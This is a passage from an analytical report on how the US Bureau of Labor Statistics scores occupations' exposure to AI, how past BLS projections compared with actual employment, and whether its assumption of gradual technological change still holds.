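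- Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched uses of its Copilot assistant to broader work activities, taking account of how often the AI succeeded and how much of the activity it could do.

The five sets of scores are on different scales, so BLS converts each score to a percentile rank. A rank of 0.8 means that 80 percent of occupations scored lower in the same source. Some sources do not cover every occupation, which leaves 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source without a score. BLS estimates the ranks for these from the other sources and the occupation's major group.

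BLS then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two ranks from observed use. Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and observed ranks of 0.50 and 0.90. Its theoretical median is 0.80, and its observed median is 0.70, the average of the two ranks. BLS does this for all 831 occupations, then sorts them into the four categories using a clustering algorithm, which groups occupations with similar pairs of medians.

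The two medians are not entirely independent. Anthropic's measure counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings suggest that AI could make it more efficient, so a mistake in those ratings can affect both medians.

TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the "very high" category, about a quarter of the total. They include customer service representatives, for whom BLS projects a 5.3 percent decline, and web developers, for whom it projects growth of nearly 4 percent. They also include personal financial advisors, for whom BLS projected 9.6 percent growth in 2024–34. The categories are not projections of employment. They do not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them, and they leave out the research on demand and regulation that analysts use for the projections.

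The theoretical sources reflect AI as it was no later than mid-2023, three years before BLS published the categories. Most of the five sources cover only language and omit image and video generation, which matters for designers and animators. The data on use are more recent, but they may overrepresent early adopters. They also don't show who was using the AI. A request to draft a contract may come from a paralegal or from someone who wants to avoid paying a lawyer.

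All five sources treat an occupation as a collection of separate tasks. If AI does nine tasks out of ten but the tenth still needs a person and delays the rest, the occupation can score as highly exposed even though employers need almost as many people as before. Because BLS uses ranks, the categories also cannot show whether AI is affecting work more than it used to, since every rank would stay the same if every occupation's raw score doubled.

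The BLS FAQ, as modified on 30 November 2026, calls AI "Super Intelligence or SI".

### Early data on the flagged occupations

In its article on the 2023–33 projections, BLS named 18 occupations that it expected AI to affect. Employment in these occupations fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026). The figures come from the OEWS, the employer survey that BLS uses for staffing patterns.

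The 18 occupations had about 10 million jobs in total. One of them, medical secretaries, was growing quickly because of demand for healthcare. Without it, employment in the group fell 1.6 percent for the second year in a row, according to the full story in the Daily Herald. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent. BLS had projected a decline of 5.0 percent over the decade from 2023 to 2033.

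Employment in some smaller occupations had fallen much further since the May 2022 survey, the last before ChatGPT's release. Employment of credit authorizers, checkers and clerks had fallen 26.2 percent in three years, whereas BLS projects a 6.2 percent decline for 2024–34. Employment of sales engineers had fallen 13.2 percent, but BLS projects 5.5 percent growth.

One year of this survey is still weak evidence about a ten-year trend. Under the three-year pooling that Sommers described, consecutive estimates share much of their data, and some of the change between them may have happened earlier. A decline can also come from a hiring slowdown or from companies moving call centers abroad, and the survey doesn't record the reason.

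A single year's change in employment can be misleading. BLS also expects AI to reduce employment of claims adjusters, but in the projections data, which draw on the same survey, their employment rose 5.6 percent between the 2024 and 2025 base years, a larger percentage change than the customer service representatives' loss that year. Extrapolating from one year is just as unreliable. If customer service employment fell 4.8 percent every year for ten years, it would end up 39 percent lower, nearly eight times the decline that BLS projected.

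The customer service projections look worse over a longer period. In the 2022–32 set, BLS projected that employment would fall from 2.98 million to 2.82 million by 2032, but the 2024 base-year figure was already 2.81 million. BLS then projected a fall to 2.66 million by 2034, but the 2025 figure was already nearly that low, at 2.67 million. BLS cautions that revisions and changes in classification can make different sets hard to compare, and the base-year figures are not independent of the survey that Bloomberg used. Still, the figures show that employment fell nearly 11 percent in three years, about twice the decline BLS had projected for ten.

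For 2025–35, BLS starts from the lower figure and projects that employment will fall another 5.3 percent, to 2.52 million. If employment kept falling as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025, it would drop below that level before the end of 2027.

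## Why BLS assumes gradual change, and how past projections turned out

BLS extends past relationships between output, hours and staffing, so its projections reflect the past pace of technological change unless an analyst overrides it. In the technical note to its August 2026 release, BLS explains why its analysts seldom do.

BLS assumes gradual change partly because it lacks data. It cannot tell which industries will gain more productivity from AI than others, and it considers any estimates it might use "highly speculative". The other reason is that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers take time to work out how to use it. An occupation also consists of many tasks, and a machine that takes over some of them may change what workers do without changing how many workers employers need. BLS therefore wants "convincing evidence" before it departs from a trend.

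BLS also admits that if technology advanced much faster than it has in the past, the historical relationships would probably no longer hold and its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". BLS is stating when its methods work, which is a weaker claim than predicting that AI will spread slowly.

BLS added an assumption about the pace of technological change to its Handbook of Methods fairly recently. The version of 8 September 2021 listed five assumptions and mentioned technology only among the unexpected events, such as wars and disasters, that could upset a projection. In a later version, BLS added a sixth assumption, that the pace of technological change "will be consistent with past experience", and warned that its methods are "not designed for extremely rapid structural change". The equations already relied on the sixth assumption in 2021, so the addition described an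 existing practice.

### Occupations thought to be at risk

For historical evidence, BLS refers readers to *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, a July 2022 article by Michael Handel in its Monthly Labor Review. Handel compiled a list of 28 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI, including truck drivers, translators, fast food workers, paralegals and radiologists.

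Handel compared employment growth in 27 of these occupations during 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with BLS's projections for 2008–18 and 2019–29. BLS doesn't count radiologists separately, so Handel used American Medical Association figures for them. If AI was destroying jobs faster than older technologies had, these occupations should have started to shrink, or to shrink faster, during the 2010s.

Employment in these occupations as a group grew 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all jobs. In the ten occupations that earlier computing had largely left unaffected, it grew 13.9 percent. The number of radiologists treating patients also rose slightly by 2019, although in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had thought the outlook for their jobs over the next five to ten years was quite negative.

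BLS had projected 7.8 percent growth for the 27 occupations, almost exactly what happened. But this was partly because large errors canceled out. The ten occupations that earlier computing had left alone ended up with about 690,000 more jobs than BLS projected, and the other 17 with about 790,000 fewer. Some of the individual errors were very large:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
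|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Laborers and freight, stock and material movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

In the last four rows, BLS underestimated a decline or missed it, as it had with typists and film processors. Some of these declines had causes other than automation. BLS researchers mostly blamed offshoring for the loss of programming jobs, and "do not call" registries and caller ID for the loss of telemarketing jobs.

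Handel also tested a well-known estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation, which Handel says covers 2010 to 2030. An occupation that shrinks 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in two decades. Only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and they held 9 percent of jobs in 1999. Many of the largest losses came from technologies that were already old, such as the office computers that replaced typists and data entry workers.

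This is good evidence that technology changed employment slowly up to 2018, but much weaker evidence about generative AI, which was hardly used at work during the years Handel studied.

### The 2014–24 projections

BLS checks its projections once the projected year has passed. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, published in April 2026, reports that employment grew 12.9 percent, about twice the 6.5 percent projected. BLS attributes the difference to the recoveries after the Great Recession and the pandemic.

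For 2014–24, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) got the direction of employment change right for 86 percent of the 22 major occupational groups. That is only slightly better than the 82 percent that anyone would have scored by guessing that every group would grow, since 18 of them did. BLS gives no such score for detailed occupations in 2014–24, but for 2008–18 it got the direction right for 78 percent of them. It was right only 52 percent of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole.

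For a better test, BLS compares its projections with a "naive" model in which every occupation keeps its base-year share of total employment. It adds up the absolute differences between each occupation's projected and actual shares. Using shares removes the error in total employment and leaves only the error in the mix of jobs.

| Total error in shares (percentage points) | BLS | Naive model |
|---|---|---|
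| Major groups, 2008–18 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| Major groups, 2014–24 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Detailed occupations, 2008–18 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Detailed occupations, 2014–24 | 19.6 | 21.1 |

These totals count each job in the wrong occupation twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. Half of each total is therefore the share of jobs put in the wrong detailed occupation, which for 2014–24 was 9.8 percent for BLS and 10.6 percent for the naive model. BLS's modeling and research made its error about 7 percent smaller than the naive model's, the same proportion as in 2008–18. BLS was closer than the naive model for 475 detailed occupations and further off for 345.

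BLS was more accurate than the naive model in two groups where automation matters a great deal. Its error was 1.44 percentage points for office and administrative support, against 2.07 for the naive model, and 0.29 for production workers, against 0.84. For healthcare support workers, BLS would have done better to assume no change.

BLS does not report how much of the error came from industry totals and how much from staffing patterns, a breakdown Veneri gave for typists in 1995. Its *Industry Projections Evaluation* gives a rough limit on the part from industry totals. The differences between the projected and actual employment shares of the 16 major sectors add up to about 5.5 percentage points. Even if all of that carried over to occupations, it would explain only about 5.5 of the 9.6 points of error for the major occupational groups. The rest must come mostly from staffing patterns or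 from shifts between industries within a sector. The limit is approximate because the industry figures leave out farms and the self-employed.

Even so, BLS made large errors for some industries. It projected 4.8 million jobs in transportation and warehousing, but the actual number was 6.7 million. It correctly projected the direction of change in 69 percent of major sectors.

Changes in the occupational classification complicate all these comparisons. BLS explains in *Methods of Projections Evaluation* that it had to convert the 2014–24 figures from one version of the classification to another, sometimes by dividing an old occupation among new ones in fixed proportions. This conversion may account for part of the measured error.

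### Did BLS project too little change?

The naive model is easy to beat, because many occupations have been gaining or losing share for decades. BLS tests its industry projections against a continuation of the previous ten years' trend, but not its occupational projections. Bishop and Carter ran that test for the 1980s in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?* (1991). They assumed that each of 12 major occupational groups' share of employment would keep changing until 1989 at the rate it had changed between 1972 and 1980.

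Their average error was 6.5 percentage points of growth. BLS's projections from 1981 were off by an average of 13.3 points, hardly better than the 13.6 from assuming that every group would grow at the same rate. BLS had expected the number of managers to grow 20 percent between 1978 and 1990, but the number had already grown 57 percent by 1989. BLS had also expected the number of machine operators to grow 14 percent, but it fell 10 percent.

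Bishop and Carter blamed a change of method. For its projections in the late 1960s and early 1970s, BLS had extended past staffing trends, and its errors were much smaller. By 1981 it was relying on a new employer survey with too little history to show trends, so it mostly held staffing patterns constant. They therefore argued that BLS had assumed less change than the historical record implied. If technology advances at its past pace, staffing patterns should change steadily rather than stay constant.

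BLS has several possible answers to this criticism. In an editor's note to the article, it pointed out that a new classification had made the 1990 projections hard to compare with actual employment. Trends for 12 broad groups are also much easier to measure than trends for several hundred occupations. Bishop and Carter were somewhat lucky too, because the error rose to 8.4 points when they adjusted their trends for the business cycle, which they considered the sounder method. Their simple trends also missed the slowdown in clerical jobs after microcomputers arrived, and they acknowledged that extrapolation fails when a big change "has not yet gotten off the ground". BLS analysts now start from past staffing trends where the data allow it, which addresses part of the criticism.

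Heppner (2024), a more recent critic, makes a broader claim in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, Heppner finds that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has understated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. For example, BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow 23 percent, but it grew 553 percent.

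Reclassification may explain part of that example. Handel's tables show 2,300 jobs in "miscellaneous mathematical occupations" in 2018 and 33,200 a year later in a new category that included data scientists, an increase too large to come from hiring alone.

The broader claim is harder to dismiss, and an independent test gives a similar figure. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, compared projected and actual changes in the employment shares of about 100 occupational groups. BLS's projections explained 25.6 percent of the variation in growth from 2010 to 2019, and 16.3 percent in the previous decade. Atalay's results imply that actual growth rates were spread 2.1 times as widely as the projected ones in the 2010s and 2.3 times as widely in the 2000s. (The ratio is the slope of the regression line divided by the square root of the share of variation explained.)

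In both decades, occupations grew about one percentage point more, on average, for each extra point of growth BLS projected (a slope close to 1). So the narrower spread of the projections does not mean that BLS should have doubled its projected changes. A good prediction should vary less than the outcome, because it can't include surprises. On Atalay's figures for the 2010s, doubling every projected change would have matched the actual spread better but increased the variance of the errors by about a quarter.

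Atalay also found that adding Frey and Osborne's automation scores to the BLS projections raised the share of variation explained from 25.6 to 33.9 percent. Among occupations with the same BLS projection, those with higher automation scores tended to grow more slowly, so BLS had missed something about automation that the scores captured. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations was therefore useful, even though their 47 percent figure was a very poor guide to how many jobs would disappear. However, Atalay fitted the weights after the outcomes were known, so they might not hold in another decade.

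On its FAQ page, BLS advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of projected changes rather than the precise values. This advice is sensible given the record, but the 52 percent score for 2008–18 suggests that even relative growth is hard to project.

### Does the assumption still hold?

A technology can improve at one speed and change employers' need for workers at another, and current evidence suggests that this is happening now.

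AI is improving quickly. When Handel wrote in 2022, programs that turned plain-language requests into code often failed or needed people to correct the results. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

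The effects on employment are much smaller so far. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI can't fully explain the decline.

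Evidence on jobs is more relevant to BLS's calculations than AI test results are, because the calculations depend on productivity and staffing. Most of the jobs evidence still fits gradual change. An important exception is customer service representatives, whose employment has fallen much faster than BLS projected.

The next nine years may be different. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* describes a disagreement about whether AI will end up assisting workers, as earlier technologies did, or keep advancing until it can do essentially all economically valuable work. BLS's argument about bundles of tasks depends on which happens. A task that still needs a person protects a paralegal's job only until software can do that task too. Slow adoption would then delay job losses but not prevent them.

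BLS revises its projections every year, so it can respond to a change once it is visible in the data. But a student who starts a four-year degree based on one set of projections can't easily start again when the next comes out.

### Publishing more than one scenario

Heppner recommends that BLS publish ranges of uncertainty. BLS could do this by publishing several projections, each with a different assumption about technology.

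BLS used to publish alternative projections, although these were for different rates of economic growth. Rosenthal (1997), then head of the projections office, recalled in the introduction to *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* that the 1984–95 projections came in high-, moderate- and low-growth versions. BLS and others made little use of the high and low versions, and for 1996–2006 BLS prepared only the moderate one. Bishop and Carter did use the low version of the 1981 projections for their comparison, because total employment had turned out very close to it.

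To build technology scenarios, BLS would need to vary productivity by industry, or vary the change factors, because an equal rise in productivity across all industries would leave employment unchanged. It could do this without data on AI's future effects, by assuming those effects and calculating the results. Total employment would be about the same in every scenario, but the mix of occupations would differ.

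BLS currently projects 355,500 claims adjusters in 2035, which implies that their share of all jobs will fall by about 9 percent. If the share fell twice as much, there would be about 322,000 adjusters, and if it fell three times as much, about 288,000. The occupation shrinks in all three cases, but the size of the decline depends heavily on how quickly insurers adopt AI.
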